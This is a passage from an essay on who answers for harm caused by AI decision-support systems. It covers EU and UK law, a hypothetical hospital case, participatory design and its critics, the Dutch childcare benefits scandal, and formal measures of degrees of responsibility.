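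Impact assessments may give patients and other affected people a say, but the law does not guarantee it. The GDPR requires an assessment before the large-scale use of health data, and Article 35(9) tells organisations to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". For the AI Act's separate assessment of fundamental rights, the European Commission's *Recital 96* says only that deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders", such as representatives of affected groups. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that this assessment is a minimum and that national authorities may examine systems more rigorously, so they could presumably require consultation too. But it also argues that the Act fully harmonises developers' duties, which would leave member states little room to make developers consult people while designing a system.

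An EU directive of 2002 gives workers stronger rights. In workplaces above a certain size, employers must consult workers' representatives on decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially. They must do so with the aim of reaching agreement, but may still go ahead without it.

The Platform Work Directive, which covers companies that organise work through apps, such as delivery services, is more specific. It gave member states until 2 December 2026 to adopt national laws to implement it. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before they introduce or substantially change automated monitoring or decision-making. The representatives may bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for one. Platforms must also seek workers' views in the data protection impact assessment and involve their representatives in regular evaluations.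 Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Hospital doctors have none of these rights because they do not work through a platform.

In private firms in Germany, works councils represent employees, and an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. A system that logs when each doctor departs from its ranking could well fall under this rule. The council could then insist, for example, that managers not use those logs to discipline doctors.

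Employees come closest to a share in design when they help decide how the system will work in their workplace. This usually still falls short, because the legal duties bind the organisation that uses the system, which has often bought a finished product whose data and model are already fixed. The AI Act only encourages voluntary codes of conduct that promote stakeholders' participation in design. Patients have less say than employees at every stage, although they bear the physical risk.

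### Professional regulation in the UK

Britain's General Medical Council (GMC), which keeps the register of doctors, sets professional standards that apply whatever tools a doctor uses. Its *Good medical practice* requires doctors to work within the limits of their competence. When a patient is harmed, doctors should explain what happened and offer an apology. A tribunal can suspend doctors or remove them from the register for serious breaches of the standards.

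The duty to explain does not depend on fault, so it resembles the answerability that Kiener defends. It also gives patients an explanation, which a payment from an insurer does not. Doctors in England and Wales who comply have some protection, because under the Compensation Act 2006 an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence.

But professional standards bind individual professionals, and software developers are not on the GMC's register. If guidance tells doctors that they answer for every decision they make with AI, while the people who built and bought the system face no comparable duty, doctors could become liability sinks. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates medical devices, has taken up this problem through a national commission on AI in healthcare. In a call for evidence that closed in February 2026, the agency asked how to divide responsibility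 among companies, healthcare organisations and individuals. Guidance for doctors would be fairer if it were based on an answer to that question.

### The hospital case in court

Suppose the hospital is in Germany and the developers put their system on the market after 9 December 2026. Several claims are possible.

| Defendant | Claimant | What the claimant must show | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
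| Developers' company | Patient | A defect in the software caused her injury | Good, because the danger to patients with weak hearts was foreseeable |
| Hospital | Patient | Its staff or its organisation fell below the required standard of care | Good if the managers never asked about rare patients |
| Doctor | Patient | He fell below the standard of a competent doctor | Uncertain, because he relied on a system with a good record but knew that her heart was weak |
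| Data suppliers | Patient | They carelessly supplied records that caused her injury | Poor, because the records were accurate |
| Developers' company | Hospital or its insurer | The company broke its contract or owes a share of the compensation | Depends on the contract and on national law |

The AI Act would be of little help to an injured patient. Its oversight duties do not cover this system before August 2028, so a patient injured earlier could not use a breach of them to establish a defect, though she might be able to use a breach of the medical-device rules. Fines under the Act would not go to her.

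Her best claim is against the company, but it would reveal the least about blame, because she has to show what was wrong with the software, not what anyone knew or should have done. A judgment in her favour would be compatible with both Matthias's view that nobody deserves blame and Smith and colleagues' view that the developers bear a large share of it. Similarly, a finding that the doctor was not negligent would not settle whether he owes her an explanation.

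A claim against the hospital would address the moral question more directly, because the court would have to examine how the managers had organised the work. But if the company's insurer pays the patient in full, she may never need to bring that claim, and the case can end before anyone asks the managers why they never checked the system's results for patients like her.

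## The argument that taking part in design restores responsibility

After the operation, a court can award the patient money, but it cannot give the doctor the knowledge he lacked when he chose surgery. Supporters of participatory design want people in his position to gain that knowledge, and some influence over the system, before they use it. Their argument combines the work of several writers and runs roughly as follows:

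1. People are responsible for a decision only if they have enough knowledge and control.
2. When someone uses an AI system, she often lacks one or both, because the system is opaque and there is no time to investigate.
3. Whether she has them depends on earlier choices, such as which data the developers used, what the screen shows and how much time the managers allow.
4. It is unfair to make her answer for decisions without giving her the means to make them responsibly, so the people who make the earlier choices must provide those means.
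5. They cannot do this reliably without her, because they do not know her work and she does not know their system.
6. Those who will answer for a system's decisions should therefore share in settling how it works.

The first two steps repeat van den Hoven's claim that users who depend on a system often have a good excuse. The excuse still holds in the next two steps, which concern an earlier time, when somebody could still have investigated and changed the system.

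The fifth step is the easiest to doubt, because developers could publish thorough test results, and managers could give doctors training and time, without involving doctors in the design. But test results cover only what somebody thought to test. Developers who know little about heart disease may never have counted the patients with weak hearts, whereas a doctor who treats such patients would probably have asked how many there were. The step is less plausible for programming errors, which doctors are no better at finding than anyone else.

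Participation can also take away people's excuses. It gives users an early chance to inform themselves, as the treadmill booklet did for John, who threw it away unread. If the doctor had met the developers and learned how few patients with weak hearts were in the developers' records, it would be much fairer to blame him for following the ranking.

### Duties that come before the task

The third and fourth steps rely on van den Hoven's idea of meta-task responsibility. *Designing for Responsibility* (Sattlegger, van den Hoven and Bharosa, 2022) gives his full definition, which is that a person with a task must see to it that conditions make it possible to do the task, and to do it without harm. If a civil servant has to make correct payments on Friday, she has a duty before Friday to make sure she will be able to. Others whose work affects hers have the same duty, and they must not prevent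 her from paying correctly.

Van den Hoven assigns this duty to both users and IT professionals. Users who know they will depend on a system should check whether it is acceptable before they act on its output. Designers must build the system so that users can do this and still think for themselves. The effort users put into checking should be proportional to the damage a wrong output could do. A brief trial could be enough before a hospital adopts software that suggests appointment times, but a system that ranks cancer treatments needs much closer examination. This rule is practical because users usually know how bad an error would be long before they know how often errors occur.

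Taking part in a system's design is supposed to let doctors act on the problems they find, which a right to examine the system does not guarantee. A doctor could study the finished product, find it unsafe for patients with weak hearts and refuse to use it for them. But if her employer would not let her refuse and the developers would not change the system, she would only have learned what was likely to go wrong.

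### Four routes to responsibility

Taking part in design could help to restore responsibility in four ways.

| Route | Condition or gap it addresses | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Knowledge condition, and so the culpability gap | Doctors learn that the training records include few patients with weak hearts |
| Control over design choices | Control condition, and so the culpability gap | Doctors can insist on a warning for such patients |
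| Duties knowingly accepted | Gap in active responsibility | A named doctor agrees to compare recommendations with outcomes |
| A hearing for those affected | Gaps in moral and public accountability | Patients can question the managers before and after any harm |

The knowledge comes from the mutual learning that Elmqvist and colleagues describe. *A Human(e) Factor in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Bezemer, de Groot and colleagues, 2019) gives many examples of what doctors can contribute. In a patient's notes, "MS" may stand for multiple sclerosis or for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. An oxygen reading of zero may mean only that a sensor has slipped. At the University Medical Center Utrecht, clinicians use such expertise to curate a database covering about 2.3 million patients. Doctors who help developers with these problems also learn where a system is likely to go wrong.

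People who take part in design learn about the system in general, so they may still be unable to tell why one patient got a high score. Bezemer and colleagues accept that useful models may never be fully transparent, but ask for as much transparency as possible about how people develop them. That transparency may be enough to meet the knowledge condition if a responsible person need only foresee that someone might get hurt. If she must foresee the particular kind of injury, meeting the condition depends on whether anyone raised that kind of injury during the design.

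Participants may also learn things that other users do not know. Bezemer and colleagues mention a system in which a certain keyword in a patient's notes counts as a warning sign. Developers might hide the keyword so that doctors do not write it just to trigger a warning. A doctor who helped design the system would know about the keyword, but her colleagues would not.

Participants can control design only if they are involved early. Bezemer and colleagues want health professionals to initiate and guide development, from the choice of data to the way the system presents its results. These professionals would, for example, steer developers away from predicting a combined risk of several lung conditions, because doctors need to know which condition to treat. In practice, developers often consult doctors only about the screen design, and many doctors feel this is too late. Elmqvist and colleagues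 cite a similar finding by Delgado and others that most participation in AI projects comes after the core decisions.

Bezemer and colleagues are mainly interested in better care, and they say only that involvement may help professionals to feel in control. *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues, 2026) interprets the proposal as a way to enable professionals to become responsible users. That requires real control, which people's feelings don't reliably reflect. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people overseeing an AI system did feel less responsible for a crash if they had only one action to choose from, but someone can also feel in control of a system that she barely influenced.

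Participants mostly gain control over risk. A doctor who persuaded the developers to add more records of heart patients would make a wrong score less likely for all of them, though she would not determine any one patient's score. If Himmelreich is right that controlling a risk is enough for responsibility, the doctor would share responsibility for the injuries that still occurred. Her influence would be smallest over general-purpose AI models, which can cost more than a billion dollars to train. Elmqvist and colleagues concede that local groups cannot realistically take part in that training, and therefore concentrate on systems that developers adapt from such models for particular kinds of work.

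Participants can also agree on who will do what before anyone uses the system. Bleher and Braun propose a continuing process in which everyone involved looks for a consensus on causal, moral and legal responsibility, and revises it as the technology and people's roles change. They do not expect one arrangement to suit every system or even every part of a system. For instance, different people may answer for a database and for its security.

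Such a process could settle some awkward questions in advance. Bleher and Braun ask how far people will keep the right to make mistakes, especially when they decline to use a system. A hospital could promise not to discipline a doctor who departed from the ranking for a documented reason and turned out to be wrong. That promise might have made it easier for the doctor in the breast cancer case to choose radiotherapy. In *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility* (2026), Sim and Choo, who studied AI in end-of-life planning and peer support, suggest stating who has the authority to decide, so that responsibility remains traceable.

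Drogt and colleagues interviewed 11 Dutch cardiologists in 2020 and 2021 about software for ruling out coronary artery disease. Ten thought that the health professional should remain fully responsible, but some were uneasy about answering for a system that was opaque and could be wrong. One thought that doctors would no longer be responsible if strict rules prescribed an action for each score the software gave. Design meetings would let doctors raise such concerns before they accepted any duties. But their acceptance would mean little if they did not understand the system or would lose their jobs by refusing. A group could also agree to leave most of the risk with someone who did not take part in the meetings.

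The fourth route is for patients and others who live with the results. Bleher and Braun want patients to take part in development from the start. They also propose complaint procedures that would let people who have been harmed find out what caused the harm. A hearing makes managers and developers explain their choices to people who can question them, although it does not make anybody blameworthy. Patients may also know things that the experts have overlooked. For example, the hospital's network was trained on doctors' past decisions, so its scores may not reflect how much patients wanted to avoid an operation.

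### The Dutch childcare benefits case

Sattlegger and colleagues use meta-task responsibility to examine a scandal that brought down the Dutch government. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authorities used a self-learning program to look for fraud in childcare benefit applications. Civil servants and data specialists in the authorities' own Allowances department had developed the program.

Each month the program gave every new application a risk score based on several dozen indicators, such as income, family status, the distance between home and childcare centre, and whether the applicant was Dutch. Civil servants reviewed every application that scored above 0.8, plus the 30 to 100 next highest, depending on how many they had time for. The program approved the rest automatically.

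The reviewers saw the score but not how the program had reached it, and they could not choose which cases to review. They could, however, label an application fraudulent. The program then adjusted its indicators based on their judgements, so the reviewers were helping to train a system they did not understand.

Families who had made small mistakes, such as leaving out a signature, had to repay up to five years of benefits in full, which could ruin them. If the sum was more than €3,000, the authorities automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence", and the family could not repay in instalments. They applied this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019, and 94% of these judgements were wrong.

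Sattlegger and colleagues found no record that the reviewers had been able to reflect on the system beforehand, either through discussion or by taking part in its design. They conclude that the developers neglected their meta-task responsibility to the reviewers. Their evidence comes entirely from published reports, so they cannot rule out unrecorded discussions.

They assign no meta-task responsibility to the reviewers, because the reviewers had no part in the design and no power over their working conditions. This seems to conflict with van den Hoven's definition, under which anyone with a task must make sure that she can do it without causing harm. The conflict disappears if people have only the duties they can fulfil. But then participation gives users a new duty instead of just helping them meet an existing one. A reviewer invited to a design meeting could reasonably ask for time and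 authority in return for taking on that duty.

### What participation could have changed

If the department had asked reviewers and parents to help design the program in 2013, reviewers who knew that foreign nationality raised the score might have objected, or at least trusted the score less. Parents who spoke little Dutch might have explained that they could not understand the application. Applicants seem to have made fewer errors after the authorities later published information in several languages, and in 2018 the program stopped using nationality because it no longer predicted much. Translating the information in 2013 would have been a cheap way to prevent some of the mistakes that officials treated as fraud.

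Participation in the design is less likely to have spared families the harshest penalties. The program selected applications for review, but law and policy determined what happened next. The hidden score therefore helps explain why the authorities investigated some groups more than others, but much less why a small mistake could ruin a family. A reviewer who saw that only a signature was missing could tell, without understanding the score, that demanding repayment of five years of benefits was disproportionate, but she needed the freedom to do something else. Sattlegger and colleagues acknowledge that most of the harm came from the enforcement policy, which was not the focus of their research.

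Officials had little of this freedom at any level. Ministers argued that the benefits system should work like a machine, without exceptions. The Ministry of Social Affairs pressed the tax authorities to pay for enforcement out of repayments and fines, while the cabinet cut the authorities' budget. The reviewers protested, and one manager noted their "resistance". But the department's legal advice was that the authorities were only carrying out existing law, and nobody resolved the reviewers' concerns.

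A design workshop in the same department would probably have ended much the same way, because its managers could not change what ministers wanted. Preventing the worst harm would have required participation in decisions about penalties and budgets, which ministers and parliament made. Sattlegger and colleagues think these institutions had meta-task responsibilities too.

Participation could have made it easier to hold someone responsible afterwards, even if it had changed nothing else. If reviewers had objected to the use of nationality at a meeting, the minutes would show who heard the objection and who overruled it, and those people could not claim ignorance. Sattlegger and colleagues, who worked from the published reports, often had to assign duties to whole departments, and they concluded that nobody could satisfactorily divide the blame among individuals.

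But they go too far when they say it would be unfair to hold the developers responsible. They themselves say that the developers deliberately used nationality as a sign of risk. Political pressure may reduce the developers' blame, but the developers knew what they were choosing.

### Rooksby's objections

The Dutch reviewers had little power to change their working conditions, and Rooksby thinks this is true of junior staff in general. Van den Hoven introduced meta-task responsibility so that users could no longer treat their dependence on a system as a complete excuse. Rooksby accepts that people should make sure they can do their own part. A man whose job is to feed a dog must keep Saturday free to buy the meat and find out which bus to take. But it seems far-fetched to say he must also make sure that the butcher and everyone else he relies on will do their part. She thinks the problem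 is more serious in an organisation, where each employee relies on many others.

One of her objections is that this is too much to expect of ordinary employees. They might notice that a system relies on a false picture of their work, but they are unlikely to find programming errors or faults that appear only when separate systems interact. If they ask an expert to look for these problems, they cannot judge the expert's work.

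Rooksby also points out that an employee may be unable to tell whether the information on her screen comes from the software or from her superiors. If employees had to verify all of it, a junior clerk would be responsible for finding out whether her bosses were deceiving her.

Rooksby concludes that the duty belongs first to the group, which should assign it to particular members in a way that is fair and likely to work. The group could appoint supervisors or commission an outside review. She also wants staff to have training, time for any checks they have to make, and safe ways to report problems, such as an internal ombudsman or an anonymous complaints centre. She admits that her view may leave no obvious person to answer for a disaster. She regards this as a different problem, but it is the main one for anyone worried about responsibility gaps. If the hospital and its suppliers share a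 duty that nobody has assigned, the managers can again say that they thought the developers were dealing with it.

A defender of participation can accept most of these objections and still argue that participatory design is one way for the organisation to carry out the inquiry it owes. Doctors would point out where the software misrepresents their work, which Rooksby agrees they may be able to do. Engineers would test the code for programming errors, so doctors would not have to, and a named manager would make sure that both things happened. Staff could also take part through elected representatives, so that no junior employee had to challenge a superior alone.

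This reply works only if somebody has to act on what staff report. The Dutch reviewers told their managers about a serious problem, and a complaints centre might have given them only another place to report it. Managers would also need a duty to either change the system or explain in writing why they had not.

The reply also narrows the original aim. If five doctors represent two hundred, the other 195 gain little knowledge or control unless the five share what they learn and win changes that help everyone. Participation can then make the hospital's decisions more responsible without making every doctor responsible for what the system recommends.

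### Users, affected people and developers

For users who really take part, participation most plausibly restores responsibility through knowledge, because they can still use what they learned during the design when a decision is urgent. In Pozzi and van den Hoven's intensive care example, a doctor would already have grounds to doubt a warning if she had learned earlier that the warnings were unreliable for a certain kind of patient.

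Taking part in design can restore responsibility through control only if users can change the system, restrict its use or depart from its output. Restoring responsibility through duties that users accept requires both knowledge and control, because a doctor cannot fairly promise to answer for something she neither understands nor influences.

People affected by the decisions benefit most from a hearing. They may also influence the design, but it would be wrong to make them responsible for the system in return. Seven of the 20 patients whom Drogt and colleagues interviewed thought patients were responsible for giving accurate information, which is reasonable when patients understand the question. But the Dutch authorities expected accurate applications from people who could not read the instructions, and did not tell them that an algorithm would process their information. Drogt and colleagues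 advise caution about assigning responsibility to patients, let alone blame.

Developers already control the design, so they do not need participation for that. They can learn about the work from users, and then they lose an excuse. If a doctor warns them about patients with weak hearts, they can no longer say that they knew too little about cancer treatment to foresee the danger. They also cannot pass their duty on to the doctor. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), which favours letting users shape how AI systems behave, argues that users' involvement does not absolve designers, developers or the organisations that deploy the systems. Users should be free to stay out of the process, and nobody should make them responsible for repairing a system they did not build.

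## The argument that participation leaves the gap open

Taking part in design can restore responsibility only if participants gain knowledge or control, and critics argue that they usually gain little of either. The strength of this criticism depends on how much a project lets its participants decide. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) assess this in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* with four questions: why the project needs participation, what participants can influence, who takes part, and what form the participation takes. They grade each answer on a scale of four modes.

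| Mode | What participants do | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | State their preferences or opinions | Doctors fill in a survey about how the screen should show the scores |
| Include | Discuss options that others have chosen | Doctors debate which of three warnings the screen should show |
| Collaborate | Help to create the options | Doctors and developers work out together which patient records to add |
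| Own | Shape the process and decide the outcome | Doctors and patients decide whether the hospital should have such a system at all |

A project can use different modes for different questions. A hospital might meet its doctors every month for a year but let them discuss only the user interface. Delgado and colleagues do not claim that every project should aim for ownership. They applied the framework to 80 research papers on participatory AI and found mostly consultation. All 80 projects let participants help shape the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model, and none let them rule out AI.

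### Participation without power

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, argue that people use "participation" for very different things. Participation as work means supplying the labour a system needs, such as labelling pictures for a training dataset. Much of this work is unpaid, and people often do it without knowing. Participation as consultation means that designers ask for people's views at short, separate events such as workshops. Participation as justice is a long-term partnership for mutual benefit, which Sloane and colleagues think is very hard to achieve in a company that needs to sell the same product everywhere.

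The doctors whose past decisions trained the hospital's network took part as workers. They probably influenced its scores more than anyone at a design workshop could, yet they learned nothing about the system and had no say in its use.

Consultation can be almost as empty. Some cities require workshops before they approve a building project, but the experts who run them may ignore what residents say. Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", presenting a project as participatory when the participants could change little or nothing. *From inclusion to illusion*, by Corsi, Melis and colleagues, compares it to ethics-washing, in which organisations talk about ethics to improve their image without changing what they do.

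Participation can also be empty even when nobody means to deceive. Several of the 12 researchers and practitioners whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time or money. One admitted that "participatory" sometimes meant two hours of people's time, but thought this was "better than nothing". Delgado and colleagues disagree because they think weak participation can exploit people or take the place of something better.

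Designers may also settle the most important question, which problem to solve, before they involve anyone else. In an overview of the field, Bondre describes research on job placement in Danish municipalities. The data scientists began with plans for an algorithm to profile individuals, while the caseworkers thought the real problem was contradictions in how their organisation worked. A workshop about the algorithm would not have resolved those contradictions.

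This objection is very strong against the claim that consultation gives people control. It also weakens the same claim about inclusion, because someone else has already chosen the options. It has less force against collaboration and hardly any against ownership.

Defenders can point to projects that participants did own. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) share many of the critics' worries, but in *Power to the People* they describe one such project in New Zealand. In 2018 Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. The community then kept the recordings from companies and insisted that Māori people build any technology that used them and be its main beneficiaries. The community could set these terms because it held data that others wanted. Doctors who use a finished product have less to bargain with, although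 a hospital that supplies patient records could make similar demands.

Even a weak consultation can give people knowledge, but knowing about a danger that they cannot remove might only count against them later.

### Consultation as a shield

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who ranked forms of citizen participation on a "ladder", warned that participation without power lets the powerful "claim that all sides were considered". Birhane and colleagues quote her warning in their discussion of AI.

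In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) examine 22 documents from three American cases: a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, a police surveillance programme in Detroit, and Oakland's law on surveillance technology. They argue that public agencies record participation in forms they can easily process, such as attendance counts and coded comments. Demands not to use a system at all do not fit these forms, so they are left out of the record. They call this the "legibility trap". An agency can then truthfully say that it consulted people. In communities that the state mainly watches and disciplines, they argue, participation "legitimates harm as consent".

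These writers argue that consultation protects the institution. It may also move blame onto the participants, a further inference that Elish's account of moral crumple zones makes plausible. Suppose five doctors attended a workshop, asked for more records of heart patients and did not get them. After the operation, the managers could say that the hospital's own doctors helped to design the system and accepted it. The doctor who chose surgery would seem to have a weaker excuse, even though neither he nor his colleagues had gained any control.

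Some indirect evidence suggests that other people might accept the managers' story. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), a study of how the public assigns blame for harm caused by AI, suggests that collaboration between people and AI could shift blame towards users. Earlier research on car crashes found that people hold users more responsible when a car is not fully autonomous. But these findings concern people who use a system, and people who helped to design it might be judged differently.

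Lupetti, Harrington and colleagues (2026) point out in *Participatory AI & Social Justice* that serious participation also takes time, money and emotional effort, often from people who have little to spare. Tawana Petty, who spent years organising against facial recognition in Detroit, described herself as "beyond exhausted".

A defender can reply that consulting people is different from getting their consent. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) describes meaningful participation as a ladder with three rungs, each of which requires the one below it. People must be informed, then consent, and then have agency, which is the capacity to shape the result. By this standard, the five doctors did not consent if nobody told them what the training records contained. If they knew and agreed anyway, they consented, but they lacked agency if they could not change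 anything.

This is a good moral answer, but it would not stop the managers from making their claim, whereas a written record might. In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani (2026) proposes a "participation ledger", a database that links each contribution to any change it led to and to a test of that change. If the developers had ignored the doctors' request, the ledger would contain the request with no change attached.

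Pandey and Saxena could object that even a compulsory record favours what officials can count and verify. A demand to scrap the system might be recorded as one more comment about scope. Mushkani concedes that organisations might focus on filling in the fields, and that some might use the ledger to punish dissent.

Shifting blame in this way is most unfair to people whom an institution only consulted or included. It may be fair to hold collaborators responsible for the parts they shaped, but not for the rest. Participants who own a project may deserve some of the blame.

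### What participants cannot know

Matthias argued that the makers of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do. Participants usually know even less about its workings, so it is hard to see how they could close the responsibility gap he described. Delgado and colleagues note that people often cannot grasp the mathematics of such systems, and that retraining on new data makes this worse. Several of their interviewees said participants did not understand the technology or the effects of design choices. Birhane and colleagues use the term "epistemic burden" for the effort of gathering enough information to question and decide. Doctors could make this effort for months and still be unable to predict any given score.

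This objection applies in every mode, because owning a system does not make it predictable.

But defenders need only claim that participants can say which failures would matter and help look for them, not that they can predict individual scores. With Mushkani's ledger, developers turn a concern into a test they repeat on every new version of the system. If residents noticed that a program for drawing public spaces kept leaving out wheelchair-accessible paths, for example, the developers would write a set of prompts and a guide for scoring the pictures. Doctors could likewise choose the records of 100 patients with weak hearts and say which recommendations would be dangerous.

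Such a test would show how often the system failed, but not which patient it would fail next. That could satisfy those who think a person need only foresee the general kind of harm, but it would not satisfy Matthias. However, people cannot write a test for a failure they have not imagined. If the system and the hospital's records software together produced a false score in a way no one had foreseen, the gap would remain, whoever had taken part in the design.

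People who own a project can also refuse a system they do not understand. Delgado and colleagues cite Ananny and Crawford's suggestion that if even people with a full view of a system cannot explain its failures, one should ask whether to build it at all. If the owners accept such a system anyway, they have chosen to run the risk, and Himmelreich's argument about military commanders suggests that this could make them responsible for the harm.

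### Staff and systems that change

Even well-informed participants may not be the people who later use the system. Some of the doctors will have left the hospital, and the developers may have retrained the network since the last meeting. Only 18 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues studied involved the same people more than once, and only three involved community members throughout.

People's priorities change too. One interviewee had asked participants to compare options in pairs so that a model could learn how they wanted to share out resources. Many started out thinking about their own access and ended up caring about other things, such as poverty. The interviewee compared the task to "trying to hit a moving target".

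Old knowledge can also mislead. A doctor who learned during the design that the scores were unreliable for patients with weak hearts might keep ignoring those scores after the developers had fixed the problem. This objection applies most to projects that consult people once, but a project that participants own can fail in the same way if they all leave after the launch.

Defenders reply that participation should not end there. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Producing AI*, propose that citizens, specialists and engineers share decisions from defining the problem to maintaining the system. Communities would have a veto, and everyone would review the system at agreed points. The proposal draws on earlier literature and on four workshops with 20 researchers, practitioners and advocates, so it does not show that such an arrangement would last. One workshop participant said that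 monthly meetings could continue only if the budget covered childcare and travel. Lupetti and colleagues also ask how participation can continue after a project's funding ends.

Continued involvement can pass on knowledge but not commitments. A new doctor can read the test results and the reasons for earlier decisions, but she has not agreed to compare recommendations with outcomes just because her predecessor did. The hospital would have to attach that duty to a post and make sure that whoever takes the post understands the duty and has time for it.

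### Models built elsewhere

The hospital's network has a single purpose, and its developers could have worked with the doctors from the start. If the hospital instead bought a product based on a general-purpose AI model, the model's supplier would have chosen the training data and shaped much of the model's behaviour before any of the doctors had heard of it.

*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) argues that a "participatory ceiling" limits how far communities can shape foundation models. One reason is that the companies that control these models have little incentive to share that control. Another is that participation works best on concrete local questions, whereas these models are supposed to work for everyone. A teacher can judge a tutoring program for her own class far more easily than she can say whether a model should prioritize being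 respectful or conveying clear intentions.

Suresh and colleagues use Delgado's framework to grade the ways suppliers seek outside opinions. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and the supplier trains the model to produce the kind they prefer, which is only consultation. Anthropic came closer to inclusion when it asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a model, but the participants had no say in what the model was for or whether anyone should use it. Outside experts who search a model for weaknesses also reach inclusion at best, because the supplier decides what to do about their findings.

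Collaboration and ownership are therefore almost impossible at the supplier's level. They may be uncommon in model-building more generally. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) mapped 131 projects that had documented some way for people to influence decisions. Even in these projects, participation was more common in problem definition, evaluation and governance than in model development or training.

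Suresh and colleagues respond by looking for influence closer to where people use the model. They propose a middle layer, called the "subfloor", where organisations in one field share data, tests and rules. Above it is a "surface" layer, where local people decide about a particular application. In one of their hypothetical examples, a tool transcribes conversations between doctors and patients. Patients' organisations could collect recordings of different dialects and accents, use them to adapt a shared model, and check it for harmful errors. Each clinic would then decide with its patients whether to use the tool. Heart specialists and cancer patients' groups could do something similar with the records of rare patients.

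This arrangement gives local people some control, but the adapted model inherits limitations from the original. The arrangement also adds parties who might be responsible. Suresh and colleagues concede that nobody has settled what a supplier owes for harm that an application causes, or what the organisations in the middle owe for faults they pass on. If a patient were harmed, the supplier, those organisations and the hospital could blame one another.

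Mushkani's ledger would let authorised representatives ask for a pause in one of the system's functions, but only the organisation using the system could enforce the pause. A hospital could refuse a new version until it passed the doctors' tests, but the hospital could make the supplier repair the underlying model only if their contract required it.

### Conditions that both sides could accept

Critics and defenders could agree that participants need real power to change or refuse a system. Pandey and Saxena point out that UTOPIA, one of the early Scandinavian projects, produced a legal agreement backed by a trade union's authority, so the workers' power did not depend on the designers' goodwill. But a legal right alone may be too weak. Oakland's law on public participation in buying surveillance technology is among the strongest in the United States, but it has an exception for "exigent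 circumstances", which the campaigners behind the law immediately recognised as a way for the authorities to evade it.

Participants' power also has to cover the decisions that cause the harm, such as the decisions about penalties in the Dutch childcare benefits case. Birhane and colleagues argue that participation cannot replace democratic politics, especially where the state uses coercion to enforce the law.

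Both sides could also accept a record of who decided what. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) calls for people to establish accountability structures together before anyone develops or deploys a system. At that stage, they could agree to record participants' requests in their own words, including requests to abandon the project, and to name whoever accepted or rejected each one. Pandey and Saxena's worry about official records would remain, but refusals would be less likely to be lost.

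Finally, participants need to stay involved after launch. Sloane and colleagues want people to be free to decline and to be compensated if they take part. For hospital doctors, this could mean paid hours for reviewing each new version, instead of meetings at the end of a shift.

A committee of doctors and patient representatives could meet these conditions if it had the authority to suspend the system for any group of patients and saw the test results for every version. If the results for patients with weak hearts were poor and the committee left the system in use for them, the woman who had the operation could fairly ask the committee's doctors to explain that decision.

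## Formal models of how responsibility is divided

Each member of a committee might be less responsible for a decision than one person deciding alone would be, depending largely on what each member has the power to do. Logicians and computer scientists have studied this by treating a decision as a game in which people or machines, called agents, make moves that together determine the outcome. Their models describe what agents control and sometimes what they know, so they help to test the conditions for blame but not to settle who deserves it.

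### Who could have prevented the outcome

An agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome that occurred if, at some point, she had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. Suppose the hospital asks three doctors to review a treatment that will in fact harm the patient. The treatment goes ahead unless at least two of them object. They vote at the same time, and all three approve. No reviewer could have stopped the treatment alone, so nobody is counterfactually responsible and there is a responsibility gap. If one objection were enough, each reviewer could have stopped the treatment, and all three would be counterfactually responsible.

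In this literature, "diffusion of responsibility" means that more than one agent is responsible for the same outcome, even if everyone agrees who those agents are. Bleher and Braun use the phrase for cases where it is unsettled who is responsible.

The definition is strict because it requires a guarantee. Suppose two objections are needed to save the patient, one reviewer objects and the other two approve. Either approver would have saved the patient by objecting, but in a secret ballot neither could be sure of that, so neither is counterfactually responsible. If they had voted aloud after the objector, each would have known that one more objection was enough, and both would be responsible.

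### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) replaces this yes-or-no test with a number. An agent whose choice was not a cause of the outcome has a degree of responsibility of 0. Otherwise, her degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make her choice decisive. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If he wins 6–5, each of his six voters has a degree of 1.

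If all three reviewers approve the treatment and it takes two objections to stop it, one colleague would have to switch before a reviewer's own vote mattered, so k = 1 and each reviewer's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If one objection is enough, k = 0 and each reviewer's degree is 1. In general, if everyone approves and it takes m objections to stop the treatment, each reviewer's degree is 1/m.

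| Reviewers | Objections needed | Could one reviewer have stopped it? | Degree for each if all approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | No | 1/2 |
| 11 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| 11 | 6 | No | 1/6 |

The formula does not include the number of reviewers, so adding reviewers dilutes responsibility in this sense only if the hospital also raises the number who must object.

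The degrees also do not have to add up to 1. Those of the six voters in the 6–5 election total 6, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that the measure "does not act like probability at all". This fits Kiener's view that one person's responsibility need not shrink because others share it.

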